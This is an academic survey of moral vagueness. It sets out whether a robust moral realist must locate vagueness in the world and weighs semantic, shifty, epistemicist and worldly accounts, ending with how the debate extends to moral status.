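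Sud therefore revises the test so that vagueness is worldly only if some claim remains unsettled in a fundamental language where every word has a settled reference. He argues that this is closer to what Barnes intended, since she says worldly vagueness must not arise from imprecise language.

Schoenfield could object that the language of elecuarks and quartons is not perfect in her sense, because someone who calls a particle an elecuark has not said whether it is an electron. This seems right, but it concedes what Sud needs. If a perfect language must settle what its words refer to, premises A and B have to establish that moral words would remain vague even in such a language, and they do not.

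Sud considers a stronger version of the argument, on which every fundamental language would have moral words with unsettled reference because their role in practical reasoning can never single out one precise property. He replies that this follows only if a fundamental language has to be one that people could speak. A language can be purely artificial, just a grammar and a list that pairs words with referents, and its words would not need to get their referents from anyone's inferences. In Sud's comparison, a list could pair each precise property of scalps that "bald" might refer to with its own word, "bald1," "bald2" and so on. No community could use words that finely, but that does not make scalps vague.

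This reply is persuasive, because if a precise and complete description of moral reality existed but humans could not express it, the limitation would be ours.

Sud also argues that the conclusion would not follow even if fundamental languages had to be spoken, because their moral words need not have the same role as English ones, and each precise word could have its own precise role. Ideal speakers might blame someone very slightly more for an act that is wrong2 than for one that is only wrong1, or try very slightly harder to avoid the act. With the invented thresholds, they would blame a person slightly more for an amputation that saves four people than for one that saves five. Sud admits that no real speaker could appreciate such small differences.

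On this last suggestion, slight differences in blame can distinguish wrong1 from wrong2, so a community that blames people a little more harshly than we do might refer to a slightly narrower range of properties. An anthropologist might then settle whether a borderline act is wrong by measuring how severely Cheryl's neighbors treat people who do what they call wrong. That is hardly better than settling it by asking how the neighbors use "permissible." Sud could reply that ordinary blame is too imprecise for such small differences to matter. He could also reply that he claims stability only for communities whose moral words have the same practical role as ours, but he would still have to say what happens when the roles differ slightly.

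### Abasnezhad on premise B

Abasnezhad (2019), in *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness*, attacks premise B more directly. The premise has two conditions. One is that a perfect language has words for the relations that make the rules of practical reasoning valid, and he points out that this only repeats premise A. Without it, premise B is the claim that a perfect language has vague words if it is indeterminate which relations make the rules valid. He objects that this assumes what Schoenfield set out to prove, that vagueness in our imperfect language carries over to the perfect one.

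He also describes how the premise could be false. Several precise relations, S1 to Sn, could agree on every clear case of "better than" and differ only on borderline cases. One might rank amputating an arm above letting a hundred people die, while another does not. It is indeterminate which of these relations makes it valid to infer from "it is better for me to do x than y" to preferring x. But a perfect language could have a separate, precise word for each relation. It would then contain a word for the one that makes the inference valid, whichever one that is, so premise A would be true. None of its words would be vague, so premise B would be false.

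The charge of begging the question is somewhat unfair, because Schoenfield supports premise B by arguing that something would have to select one precise relation from its many neighbors. But that reason applies only if the perfect language has a single word for "better than." If every candidate has its own word, nothing has to select among them. Abasnezhad's objection therefore succeeds, provided that the relations S1 to Sn exist and a complete description of reality would mention or imply them. Sud's artificial language depends on the same condition, since a list can pair "wrong1" and "wrong2" with precise moral properties only if those properties exist.

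### The price of precise moral properties

Sud acknowledges this commitment at the outset. On a semantic account, the candidate referents of "bald" include having fewer than 50,000 hairs and having fewer than 49,999. These properties are uncontroversial, because they exist wherever there are hairs to count. For "wrong," the realist needs an equally dense series of precise moral properties, which Sud calls a plenitude. He says she can hold either that all of these properties are fundamental or that they rest on a smaller number of fundamental moral properties that moral theorists have yet to discover.

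He grants that neither option may seem attractive. But he says that any realist who places moral vagueness in language has to choose one of them, whether or not moral words are stable, so this drawback cannot support Schoenfield's argument from stability. He is right about that, but the drawback still matters to a realist deciding whether to accept a semantic account at all.

Pruss (2022) argues against the option on which all the precise properties are fundamental. Robust realism, according to Pruss, implies that moral obligation is central to our lives in a way that nothing else could be, so it cannot be one of many things that fit our usage equally well or almost as well. If it were, asking exactly what "obligatory" covers would be like asking exactly how little hair makes a man bald, and we could use the word differently and lose nothing. Pruss thinks that questions about moral obligation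 are not verbal in this way.

The plenitude also conflicts with a demanding form of realism that Matti Eklund calls ardent realism. As Schroeter and Schroeter (2021) explain, an ardent realist thinks that reality itself privileges some ways of valuing actions, so if two communities endorse incompatible normative frameworks, at most one can be right. Suppose that one community lives by wrong1 and another by wrong2. The first condemns the amputation that saves five people, and the second allows it. If both properties are equally fundamental, reality seems to privilege neither community's way of valuing actions.

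A realist could reduce the problem by saying that reality privileges the whole family of properties from wrong1 to wrongn over all other properties. Both communities would then be right to condemn cutting off an arm to save one person, and a community that allowed this would be mistaken. Reality would leave only borderline cases unsettled, and many people already suspect that these have no single right answer. The definition of robust realism allows this view. But anyone who became a realist because she thought that reality settles how to act would have to give up part of that idea.

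Sud's more recent *Vagueness, Normativity, and Inescapable Questions* offers a way to answer Pruss. Sud accepts that moral questions stay open in a way that questions about baldness do not. Once we know how many hairs Harry has and judge that he is borderline bald, we would be confused to go on wondering whether he is bald. But if Regina has promised to go to a friend's party and on the way meets a stranger whose need for help is neither trivial nor urgent, she may reasonably go on wondering what she should do, even when she knows every relevant detail.

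Sud explains the difference by the questions' purposes. We ask whether Harry is bald to find out what the world is like, and a precise question about the number of his hairs does this better. Regina asks what she ought to do in order to decide what to do. If someone tells her that she "ought1" to help the stranger and "ought2" to go to the party, she still has to decide. She cannot drop her question, because no precise question can replace it. Sud concludes that her lasting perplexity is not evidence of a hidden fact about what she ought to do. If he is right, moral questions can feel more than verbal even when several precise properties fit our moral words equally well.

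Sud assumes in his explanation that properties themselves are never vague, so the explanation is not independent evidence against worldly vagueness. His example also shows how little the plenitude would help someone in Regina's position. An all-knowing speaker of the precise moral language could list every exact moral property of each option and still not know which to choose. On a worldly account, she would not know because it is unsettled whether she ought to help the stranger. On the semantic account, with its plenitude, every precise moral fact is settled, but she still lacks an answer.

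On the second option, the precise properties are not fundamental. Sud suggests that a few fundamental moral properties might give rise to wrong1, wrong2 and the rest, just as a few physical properties give rise to a great many precise properties of scalps. The vagueness of "wrong" would then give us no more reason to expect vagueness in a completed moral theory than the vagueness of "bald" gives us to expect it in fundamental physics.

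Suppose, for example, that the only fundamental moral quantity were the exact strength of the moral reasons against an act. Each precise kind of wrongness could then consist in having reasons against it above a certain strength. This would give the realist her plenitude without making many nearly identical properties fundamental. But a complete description of the fundamental facts would mention only the strength of reasons and could leave out wrongness. Schoenfield notes that a theory on which morality is entirely a matter of degree, with no all-or-nothing terms such as "permissible," contains no moral vagueness. A realist who took this option would be close to such a theory. For her, asking whether the amputation that saves five people is wrong would be asking where on the scale the word "wrong" begins to apply, and Pruss's complaint about verbal questions would arise again.

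The undiscovered theory might not take this form, and Sud leaves its content open. It is also coherent to be a realist about reasons but not about wrongness. However, a realist who began by thinking that wrongness is a single, deep feature of the world must give up that belief on either option. The first makes wrongness one of many such features, and the second makes it not a deep feature at all. She can still take one of these options, but only if she cares more about avoiding worldly vagueness than about keeping wrongness single and fundamental. Sud says that someone who rejects the second option, insists that fundamental languages be spoken, and doubts that anyone could draw such fine distinctions should accept worldly vagueness, though the stability of moral words would no longer be her reason for doing so.

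### Does the survey settle borderline cases?

Abasnezhad and Wen also defend the shifty view, and they mainly try to explain why Cheryl and her partner could not settle their question by studying survey data.

Abasnezhad's explanation covers two possibilities. If the abortion at 150 days is a borderline case, competent speakers in the survey should hesitate or disagree, and more data will not settle whether it is permissible. Similarly, if John is borderline tall, learning that his height is 177.65746 centimeters does not settle whether he is tall. But if most speakers say that the abortion is permissible, the rules for using "permissible" already cover it, and Cheryl is not fully competent with the word, like someone who doubts whether a person 195 centimeters tall is tall.

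The first half of this explanation is plausible, but it does not apply to Schoenfield's story, in which the couple discover that usage had already settled the case. The second half sets the standard for competence too high. A person of 195 centimeters is far above the borderline region. Someone only slightly above it might also be clearly tall by the community's standards, yet a fully competent speaker could be unsure about him. Cheryl may be similarly unsure about an abortion that falls just inside the clear cases.

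Abasnezhad raises further doubts about what surveys can show. It is vague how large a majority would settle how a word applies. A survey also records what people say at one time, whereas a word's meaning depends on unwritten rules that develop over a long period. He mentions Pluto, which we now know is not a planet, though people surveyed a few decades ago would presumably have said it was.

These are good reasons to distrust a single survey. But even if the anthropologist had brought a hundred years of careful records, Cheryl would still have been reading about how people talk, and it would be just as odd for that to resolve her moral doubt. Pluto is also an awkward example for a defender of the shifty view. If everyone was wrong to call Pluto a planet, something other than usage must have kept the word from covering it, which suggests that the word was stable. Abasnezhad therefore shows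 that survey data would often fail to settle a borderline case, but not that defenders of the shifty view can avoid letting linguistic data settle some moral questions. He claims only to answer Schoenfield's argument, and leaves it to others to develop a shifty account that makes sense of moral deliberation.

### Wen's shifty account

On Wen's supervaluationist account, the claim that a borderline act is permissible is neither true nor false. Wen tries to explain how usage can change the reference of "permissible" by adapting a theory of names that Gareth Evans published in 1973. On this theory, speakers associate a name with a growing file of information, and the name refers to whatever matches the dominant part of the file. "Madagascar" once referred to a part of the African mainland. After Marco Polo apparently misunderstood a report from sailors, Europeans began to associate the name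 with descriptions of the large island, and it eventually came to refer to that island.

According to Wen, something similar can happen to "permissible." Speakers add descriptions to its file, such as "applies to an abortion at 150 days" or "applies to killing one person to save a thousand." If enough of them add the same descriptions, the word's reference shifts.

This seems to bring back the anthropologist, since she could record what people have added to the file. Wen replies that speakers contribute to a word's reference but do not control it, just as human activity contributes to global warming without controlling how far temperatures rise. Speakers cannot predict when a change in the file will be large enough to shift the reference, or what the word will then refer to. They cannot even ensure that it will refer to anything. In one of Evans's examples, villagers use the name "Goldilocks"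 for a girl, but sometimes they see and describe her twin sister instead. Their descriptions may end up fitting neither girl. Wen accepts that "permissible" could lose its referent in this way, and thinks this would explain why some moral claims lack a truth value.

But the anthropologist case is about evidence, and people can have evidence about things they do not control. No one planned the change in the meaning of "Madagascar", for example, yet scholars have been able to investigate it by studying how people used the name. If the reference of "permissible" depends on the contents of a shared file and on when a change in that file becomes large enough, then experts with enough information about the community, such as Cheryl and her partner, could sometimes work out what the word refers to.

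Wen could avoid the problem by saying that reference also depends on something that can't be learned from facts about speakers, such as the moral character of the acts themselves. Cheryl would then need to know some moral facts as well as the survey results. But the more the moral character of acts determines the reference of "permissible," the less reason we have to expect its reference to change with every slight change in usage. So either the anthropologist case is still a problem for Wen's account, or the account moves closer to the stable view.

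Wen also faces a conflict with robust realism, and offers three ways to reduce it. One is to say that usage affects the reference of vague moral terms but not of precise ones. This does not help Cheryl, whose question involves a vague term. Another draws on Philippa Foot, who ties moral truths to the kind of creature one is. Wen suggests that if our moral language had changed radically, we would probably have been very different creatures, with a morality of our own. But the members of Liberal are human beings like us, so this cannot explain why their word "permissible" refers to something else.

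Wen's remaining proposal is to replace robust realism with a minimal version, on which some moral claims are true but there is no further commitment about what moral properties are like. Wen expects minimal realists to lose little by accepting the shifty account, but concedes that robust realists will probably have a hard time with it. Since Schoenfield's thesis concerns only robust realism, a realist who adopts this proposal gives up robust realism without refuting the thesis.

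## Could there be a sharp boundary that we cannot know?

A realist who doubts that the vagueness lies in our words may say that "permissible" has an exact boundary that nobody can find. On this view, there is a longest time, to the second, for which Darryl may look away from his daughter. Wright (1995) says in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that anyone who holds such a view must make it credible that sharp cutoffs exist. She must also explain why we cannot locate them and don't even have a clear idea of what locating one would be like.

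One argument for the cutoffs is that other theories have trouble avoiding them. If a philosopher replaces the line between permissible and impermissible diversions with a zone of borderline cases, the zone needs edges, and an exact second at which diversions start to be borderline is no easier to believe in than the original line. If the edges are blurred too, then "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a buffer zone between true and false cannot eliminate the sharp line. The epistemicist accepts the line and keeps ordinary logic. But Dougherty notes that many people find it incredible that our untidy use of "bald" could fix an exact number of hairs.

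### Why a true guess is not knowledge

Timothy Williamson, who has done the most to popularize epistemicism, argues that we cannot know where the boundary lies because what a word refers to depends on how people use it. Suppose that being bald is having fewer than 3,832 hairs on one's scalp, and someone happens to say so. She is right, but Williamson denies that she knows it. People could easily have used "bald" slightly differently, so that it referred to having fewer than 3,831 hairs. Whatever led her to say so could easily have led her to say the same thing in that case, and she would have been wrong.

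This argument relies on a requirement called safety, which is roughly that a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it. Someone who happens to read the correct time from a stopped clock does not know the time, because a minute later she would have read the same time and been wrong. With "bald," the danger of error comes from language. The speaker could easily have used the same words to say something false, no matter how carefully she counts hairs.

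The explanation allows that we can know clear cases. No slight change in usage would stop "bald" from applying to a man with no hair at all, so we can know that he is bald. We are ignorant only about men near the boundary.

Sorensen once suggested that epistemicists do not need to explain our ignorance. Schoenfield sides instead with Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor, who point out that Williamson's explanation lets epistemicists answer critics who ask why nobody can say where the cutoffs are, if they exist. It also lets them distinguish vagueness from other kinds of ignorance.

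### Epistemicism and the anthropologist

Williamson's explanation works only for shifty words, whose reference changes with usage. If "bald" would have kept its reference when usage changed, the change could not have made the announcement about 3,832 hairs false. To cover moral vagueness, then, the explanation needs "permissible" to be shifty too. Schoenfield thinks that the anthropologist's data could then, once again, settle in principle whether Cheryl's abortion is permissible, though with extreme difficulty.

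In *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (2022), John Hawthorne replies that this objection misunderstands Williamson, who thinks we couldn't find out whether a borderline man is thin by studying how people use the word. Williamson allows that the reference of "thin" depends on physical facts, including facts about usage, but he holds that there is no algorithm for calculating meaning from use. A person can know all the facts on which something depends and still not know the thing itself. For example, whether a man is thin depends on his measurements, but someone who knows them exactly may still not know if he is thin. Similarly, someone could know everything about how people use "thin" without knowing exactly which property it refers to.

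Hawthorne also considers a conditional that begins with a precise description of usage and of Darryl's situation and ends with "then Darryl may look away for 31 seconds." This conditional may be a necessary truth. But it may also be borderline, because its final words could easily have meant something slightly different that would have made it false. An expert could then know that the description was accurate and still be unable to draw the conclusion.

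This is a good answer about borderline cases, but it is less complete for Schoenfield's story, in which the abortion turns out to be clearly permissible. Epistemicists think people can know about clear cases, and an expert who saw that nearly everyone called much later abortions "permissible" might reasonably infer that this one was far from the boundary. The survey would then have answered Cheryl's question. To resist this conclusion, Hawthorne would have to rely on his separate point that knowing which property a word refers to is different from knowing whether a given act has it.

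In response to a referee's question, Hawthorne imagines an anthropologist with superhuman powers who has surveyed the world down to the smallest particle, knows exactly how reference depends on such facts, and tells Cheryl that "permissible" applies to her abortion. Williamson must allow for such an anthropologist, because he does not claim that borderline cases would be unknowable to every possible mind. Hawthorne sees nothing odd in Cheryl treating the question as settled. This seems right, but the anthropologist knows far more than how people talk. It knows which property "permissible" refers to, and it also knows that this abortion has that property, which a realist would count as moral knowledge. Schoenfield never denied that moral knowledge could settle Cheryl's question.

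Under epistemicism, if Cheryl knows that an abortion is a borderline case, she knows that she will not find out whether it is permissible, so Hawthorne thinks it would be somewhat odd for her to deliberate at length. She can still worry that it is impermissible and give that possibility some probability.

This does not solve the other problem with shifty moral words, that we would not really disagree with the members of Liberal about 50-second diversions. Domosławski (2022), who defends an epistemicist theory of how moral terms refer, says that everyone, not only the epistemicist, has to reconcile the arguments for shifty reference with the puzzles it creates. But a robust realist has a further difficulty. If a slight change in usage would give "permissible" a new referent, there must be another precise property close by for it to refer to, and another close to that one. The Williamsonian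 realist therefore needs the same plenitude of precise moral properties as a realist who gives a semantic account. She must also say that exactly one of them is permissibility, and that its neighbors would have had the name if people had spoken a little differently.

### Missing truthmakers and a reference lottery

Sorensen later offered an explanation of our ignorance that does not depend on shifts in reference. A truthmaker is whatever in the world makes a claim true, as a dog in the park makes it true that there is a dog in the park. Sorensen holds that some claims about borderline cases are true although nothing makes them true. He thinks we know contingent truths, which could have been false, through causal connections with their truthmakers, so we have no way to learn a contingent truth that has no truthmaker.

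Schoenfield gives three reasons why this does not work for morality. One is Mark Jago's argument that, on Sorensen's view, only contingent truths can lack truthmakers because of vagueness, whereas moral truths are plausibly necessary. Hawthorne points out that many ordinary moral claims are contingent. For example, Darryl is permitted to look away for one second, but he might not have been if he had learned that someone would torture his daughter as a result. But this does not help Sorensen much, because if we describe Darryl's circumstances completely, the claim that he is permitted to look away for 31 seconds in exactly those circumstances is necessary if true, and it is still just as borderline.

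Schoenfield next argues that realists do not usually think we learn moral truths through causal contact with their truthmakers, any more than we learn mathematics that way. If truthmakers play no part in how we know that cruelty is wrong, their absence cannot explain why we don't know where permissibility ends. This seems to be her best argument against Sorensen, because it would apply even if some moral truths lacked truthmakers. She adds that his account makes the cutoffs unknowable in principle, while Williamson's makes them unknowable only for creatures like us. Some philosophers, she notes, deny that any moral fact could be unknowable in principle.

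Kearns and Magidor express some sympathy for a different proposal, based on work by Wylie Breckenridge and Magidor. On this view, someone who says "let *n* be a natural number" refers to one particular number, although nothing explains why it is that number and not another. Perhaps vague words get their exact referents in the same arbitrary way. We would then not know where the boundary of "permissible" lies because nothing about our usage or the world favored one candidate over its neighbors.

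Kearns and Magidor recognize that this proposal does not explain what is special about vagueness, since "let *n* be a natural number" is not vague. Schoenfield adds a dilemma. If nobody could find out which property won the lottery, some moral facts are unknowable in principle. If someone could, Cheryl could resolve her doubts by learning the result in her community, which is no better than resolving them with survey data. Also, if Cheryl wants an abortion, the fact that "permissible" happened to land on one property rather than another very similar one gives her no obvious reason to refrain.

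Schoenfield observes that Williamson's account and the lottery are both theories about knowledge that depend on claims about reference. Williamson's account requires reference to be shifty, and the lottery requires it to be arbitrary. She thinks a realist should accept neither claim about moral words.

### A boundary drawn by the world

A robust realist has a simpler way to believe in a sharp boundary. She can say that one property of permissibility is far more natural than its neighbors, that our word "permissible" stably refers to it, and that we do not know exactly where it ends. The world would then fix the exact line, so she does not have to explain how our untidy usage could. Dougherty presents this as the less controversial kind of epistemic account and suggests that someone could combine it with a semantic account of "bald."

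Hawthorne calls this the "classical magnets" view, but he adds that even a very natural property cannot remain a word's referent through every change in usage. Suppose a series of possible communities runs from ours to one where "morally good" means "made of gorgonzola cheese," and each community speaks almost exactly like the last. Somewhere in the series, two neighboring communities must use "morally good" to refer to different properties. The realist therefore has to assume that our community is not close to a point where the reference changes.

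On the classical magnets view, Cheryl couldn't learn anything about her abortion from the survey or the lottery, at least not by finding out what "permissible" refers to. But Schoenfield says the view is not an account of moral vagueness, because it implies that there isn't any. We don't know how many stars there are, and nobody takes this to show that "star" is vague or that the universe contains a vague number of them. Hawthorne agrees, at least for Williamson's version of epistemicism, which says that vagueness requires shifty reference. He compares the boundary of permissibility to facts about consciousness. Some creatures may be conscious even though humans have no way to tell, and this would be what he calls "plain old ignorance."

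So the view is not a counterexample to Schoenfield's thesis, which is only that *if* there is moral vagueness, a robust realist must locate it in the world. But people who ask whether there is a decisive millisecond in the incubator want to know whether a sharp line exists, whatever philosophers call our failure to find it, and her reply does not settle that. Her argument does not refute a robust realist who holds that the line exists and that we are merely ignorant of it, since on that view all-knowing speakers would know where the line was, and their language could be perfectly precise.

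The comparison with stars is imperfect, though, because we know what it would be to count the stars and roughly why we can't. If one philosopher said that Darryl may look away for at most 31 seconds and another said 32, it is hard to imagine what kind of discovery would show which of them was right. This is the second thing Wright asks an epistemicist to explain, and saying that our moral powers are limited does not explain much. The comparison with consciousness is closer, because there too we may have no idea what would count as finding out.

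### Must moral facts be knowable?

If there is a hidden moral boundary, there are moral facts we cannot know, and several philosophers find this unacceptable. Dougherty gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend at seven and needs a taxi to arrive on time. She is obliged to pay a reasonable fare but not an enormous one. If there is an exact limit of, say, $35.41, no amount of reflection seems likely to reveal it. Bernard Williams and Judith Jarvis Thomson, among others, hold that moral facts must be capable of guiding action. Dougherty argues that if they are right, she should at least be able to use the limit to decide which fare to pay, and she cannot do this if she cannot know it.

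Constantinescu, in *Moral Vagueness*, thinks a realist can resist this argument, because we often have to act on beliefs that fall short of knowledge. Someone could pay the fare because she correctly believed she was obliged to. He thinks the deeper problem is justification. Abe, a psychotherapist, has promised to spend Saturday with his family when a distraught patient, Ben, phones for help. Abe is permitted to spend one hour with Ben but not eight. Suppose the exact limit is four hours, or 14.4 trillion nanoseconds. Many realists hold that moral facts are reasons, which would give Abe a reason to leave before one more nanosecond passes. But Abe cannot know this, since anything that justified him in placing the limit there would equally justify placing it a nanosecond earlier.

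Constantinescu grants that bias or poor reasoning can hide a reason from the person it applies to. But he proposes that a genuine reason must be one she could come to know, and could use to justify acting, if she reasoned as well as possible. He thinks it is almost empty to call something a reason if it could not be anyone's reason even then.

Williamson's epistemicism may be able to satisfy this condition. On this view, humans cannot locate the boundary, but Hawthorne quotes Williamson's remark that our borderline cases might not be borderline for creatures with far greater cognitive powers. Constantinescu considers a similar reply. If we learn moral truths through some kind of rational intuition, as many non-naturalists believe, then someone with perfect reason could see where permissibility ends. He imagines Mia, who wakes up one morning with this ability. His condition therefore counts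 most strongly against Sorensen's view, on which even Mia could not know where the boundary lies. Constantinescu also cites Derek Parfit's claim that people with decisive reasons to act would choose to do so if they were rational and fully informed. Hawthorne replies that if being fully informed includes knowing what is permissible, Parfit's claim does not support the idea that all moral truths are knowable.

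Hawthorne also questions whether epistemicism implies unknowable moral facts at all, since a fact may be unknowable under one description and knowable under another. He introduces "Roger" as a name for the number 1 if he is happy and for 0 if he is not. Suppose he is happy, but only as a borderline case. Nobody can then know that the sentence "Roger is 1" is true, although the fact it expresses is arguably just that 1 is 1. This is unlikely to satisfy someone who wants moral facts to guide action. Darryl might know many facts about a 31-second diversion under precise descriptions, and one of them might be the fact that the diversion is permissible. But knowing that fact would not help him decide unless he could recognize it as the fact that the diversion is permissible.

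Hawthorne's main reply is that the trouble comes from ordinary logic and some obvious truths, not from epistemicism. He argues as follows:

1. Darryl may look away for one second.
2. Darryl may not look away for 300 seconds.
3. So it is false that, for every number of seconds, if he may look away for that long, he may look away for one second more.
4. So there is a number *n* such that he may look away for *n* seconds but not for *n* + 1.
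5. There is no number of which anyone is in a position to know that it is the *n* in question.
6. So there is a number *n* such that he may look away for *n* seconds but not for *n* + 1, and nobody is in a position to know this.

Anyone who thinks that humans might find the exact second can run the argument with nanoseconds. To address Constantinescu's objection, Hawthorne adds that if a diversion of a given length is permissible, its permissibility is a reason, and if it is impermissible, its impermissibility is a reason. It follows that two neighboring diversions give Darryl different reasons and that nobody can identify which two. Every theory that keeps classical logic and the obvious premises has to accept this, including supervaluationism. Barnes and Williams's worldly account is also classical, so Schoenfield could not escape the argument by adopting it. Hawthorne suggests that Dougherty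 is in effect using ethics to argue against classical logic.

The argument still leaves a difference between the theories. A supervaluationist accepts that there is a last permissible second but denies that any particular second is the last one, so she does not think Darryl is failing to find an answer. The same goes for someone who thinks the matter is unsettled in the world itself. Only the epistemicist says that one particular number is the right answer and that Darryl should stop there although he cannot know it. If unknowable moral facts are objectionable because they impose requirements we cannot follow, the epistemicist's are more objectionable. But Hawthorne has shown that critics cannot simply object to the sixth statement. They have to explain why accepting it is a problem for an epistemicist but not for a supervaluationist.

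An anti-luminosity argument leads to a similar conclusion. Williamson introduced this type of argument to show that a condition can hold without our being in a position to know that it holds. Such arguments usually start from the idea that knowledge needs a margin for error. As Constantinescu explains it, if we can't tell two neighboring cases apart, we can't know that something is true in one when it is false in the other. Suppose, then, that Darryl can know that he may look away for *n* seconds only if he may also look away for *n* + 1. If he could know that each permissible diversion was permissible, then since he may look away for one second, he may also look away for two, then three, and so on up to 300. Since 300 seconds is too long, some diversion must be permissible although he cannot know that it is.

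This reasoning derives our ignorance from a general claim about knowledge, whereas Hawthorne treats our ignorance as an obvious premise. It also does not require the ignorance to come from shifty reference. But the margin someone needs depends on how well she can discriminate. Mia can tell a permissible diversion from an impermissible one that lasts a nanosecond longer, so she would need no margin. The reasoning therefore counts against the claim that people like us could know every moral fact, but leaves open whether an ideal reasoner could.

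### Can a nanosecond matter so much?

A different objection would remain even if someone could find the boundary. Dougherty imagines a case where it is permissible to break someone's little toe only if this also gives her some minimum number of milliseconds of pleasure. If the minimum is exact, an act that gives her one millisecond less is wrong. Plausibly, such a tiny difference could not make a very important moral difference. Dougherty infers that if boundaries are sharp, the difference between permissible and impermissible acts matters less than we usually think. He quotes a similar remark by Theodore Sider, who was discussing whether a just God could send one person to heaven and another to hell when their lives were almost the same.

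Constantinescu shows what is troubling about this by returning to Mia, who praises Abe if he leaves Ben a nanosecond before the limit but would have scolded him if he had left a nanosecond after it. Matthew Kramer argues that there are no unknowable obligations, because they would make morality unfair. A robust realist can answer that we discover moral facts and cannot reject those we find unfair. Constantinescu accepts this answer and tries to put Kramer's point in metaphysical terms. He proposes that if one kind of property depends on another, two things cannot differ greatly in the first without differing greatly in the second. A pencil cannot go from long to short by losing a nanometer, and an act should not go from praiseworthy to blameworthy because of a nanosecond.

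The principle is less damaging to epistemicism than it may seem. According to epistemicists, a pencil can stop being long when it loses a nanometer, even though its length has hardly changed. Similarly, an act can become impermissible without becoming much worse. Suppose that staying with Ben is not wrong for up to four hours, and then becomes gradually more wrong. It starts to be wrong at an exact moment, but it never suddenly becomes seriously wrong. If Abe left a nanosecond late, Mia would be right that he had acted wrongly, but she would have almost no reason to scold him.

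Hawthorne thinks Constantinescu's argument from proportionality fails, but that it raises important and neglected questions about continuity in both metaphysics and ethics. He examines these questions as an epistemicist and holds that thinking about sorites series can help us decide which moral theories to accept. The example of Abe suggests one way it could. If a tiny change in circumstances should never make the seriousness of a wrong jump, then a theory that allows such a jump is flawed, whether or not its boundaries are vague.

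Such a jump is harder to avoid in the incubator case than in Abe's. If killing any being with full moral status is gravely wrong, and killing the same being a millisecond earlier was permissible, then a single millisecond makes an enormous difference. The epistemicist has to accept this or hold that killing the developing human becomes slightly wrong at an exact moment and then more seriously wrong as the human develops. Someone who holds a worldly account that keeps classical logic faces much the same choice, because on that account too there is a first millisecond at which the being has full moral status, though nothing settles which one it is.

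## Does an argument about permissible acts carry over to moral status?

Schoenfield uses "moral vagueness" mainly to mean vagueness about which acts are permissible. Whether the being in the incubator has moral status is a different question, and one question can be unclear when the other is not. Darryl's daughter and the person who might lose an arm clearly have full moral status, yet it is unclear how long Darryl may look away and how many lives would justify the amputation. Even in Abortions, a case could be borderline because the fetus's status is unclear, or because it is unclear how its claims compare with the woman's claim to decide what happens in her own body.

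Conversely, suppose the being in the incubator is a borderline case of moral status on day 150, but its parents long for it to live and a stranger wants to destroy it for fun. The stranger clearly may not do this, because it would harm the parents. So a realist who accepts Schoenfield's conclusion about permissible acts still needs an argument that vagueness in moral status is a feature of the world.

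### What has to be added

The objection to shifty moral words applies to "full moral status" almost without change. Imagine that people in Liberal apply the phrase to slightly younger fetuses than we do. If the phrase is shifty, they and we can both be right, and Cheryl could learn whether her fetus has the status of a child by surveying how her neighbors use the phrase. That is at least as hard to believe as that she could learn from a survey whether an abortion is permissible.

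The case against a word that is stable but semantically vague is harder to apply to moral status, because one of its premises is that a perfect language has moral words. Even a robust realist might think that only some moral facts, such as those about reasons or obligations, are fundamental, and that "moral status" is a convenient way to summarize some of those facts. A perfect language would then have no word for moral status, and the vagueness of our phrase would not show that the world is vague.

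A realist could extend the argument to moral status by saying that moral status is itself a fundamental property. A perfect language would then need a word for it, and Schoenfield's reasoning would apply as it does to "permissible." Moral status could be fundamental even if beings have it because of other features, such as the ability to suffer. Robust realists count wrongness as part of the world's deep structure, even though acts seem to be wrong because of other features, such as cruelty. A better objection is that it is hard to see what further fact about a being's status there could be once it is settled which acts would wrong it and how seriously.

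The alternative is to say that moral status reduces to facts about which acts would wrong the being. Dung (2024), in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, explains that an act wrongs a creature if it is wrong because it violates that creature's interests and not someone else's. If this is all that moral status amounts to, the argument could go as follows:

1. A being has moral status if and only if some possible act would wrong it.
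2. A perfect language has a word for wronging a being, and that word is vague.
3. There is a being such that, even for all-knowing speakers of that language, it is unsettled whether any possible act would wrong it.
4. So it is unsettled in the world whether that being has moral status.

Schoenfield's argument by elimination seems to support step 2 about as well as it supports her own conclusion, provided that wronging a being is as fundamental as permissibility. But her examples do not support step 3. Darryl would clearly wrong his daughter by ignoring her for five minutes, so she clearly has moral status, even if ignoring her for many shorter periods would be a borderline wrong. Step 3 requires a being for which even the worst treatment is at most a borderline wrong. The incubator example is a better place to look for such a being, because it involves no pregnant woman's claims and only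 the being's development changes from one case to the next. For the argument to cover *full* moral status, step 1 would have to mention particular wrongs, such as killing the being to save two others.

Sud's reply also applies to moral status. People who judge that a being has moral status typically take its interests into account and feel guilty if they harm it. On his theory, "moral status" would refer to whatever property makes these responses most rational. If several precise properties tie for this, the phrase is both stable and semantically vague. As before, the reply requires the realist to accept a plenitude of precise moral properties.

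### Persons and conscious beings

Sud says that "being conscious" and "being a person" are also plausibly stable and open to sorites series. If stability and vagueness together were evidence of worldly vagueness, he says, consciousness and personal identity would give us a new argument for it. He opposes worldly vagueness, so he takes this as a reason to find an answer to Schoenfield.

His remark bears on moral status because many philosophers think that consciousness or personhood gives a being its moral status. If it can be unsettled in the world whether a being is conscious, its moral status might be unsettled too, even if morality adds no vagueness of its own. This argument for worldly vagueness would not need the premise that moral properties are fundamental.

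It is also less clear how Sud could block it. Suppose a community used "conscious" much as we do but refused to apply it to fish. We would naturally say that they were mistaken about fish, not that their word covered fewer animals. Sud explains the stability of "wrong" by its role in blame, but "conscious" seems mainly to describe. We do go from "it is conscious" to caring about its pain, but this seems reasonable only because consciousness already matters. A semantic account of the vagueness of "conscious" therefore needs another explanation of why the word is stable.

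### Three places where vagueness can enter

A being's moral status depends on some property of the being, which philosophers call its ground. A moral principle links the ground to the status, and we use a word for the result. Any one of these can be vague while the other two are precise. Suppose that the ground is the capacity to feel pain, and consider the being in the incubator on day 150:

| Source of vagueness | What the being can feel | What morality requires | What "full moral status" means |
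|---|---|---|---|
| The ground | Unsettled whether it can feel pain at all | Exact: any being that can feel pain has full moral status | Exact |
| The principle | Exact: it can feel faint pain for half a second | Unsettled how much capacity for pain is enough | Exact |
| The word | Exact | Exact: one may kill it to save three others but not to save two | Unsettled whether this much protection counts as "full" |

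Vagueness in the word is harmless. In the bottom row, every question about how to treat the being has an answer. The only question left is about vocabulary, and a survey of usage would be a sensible way to settle it.

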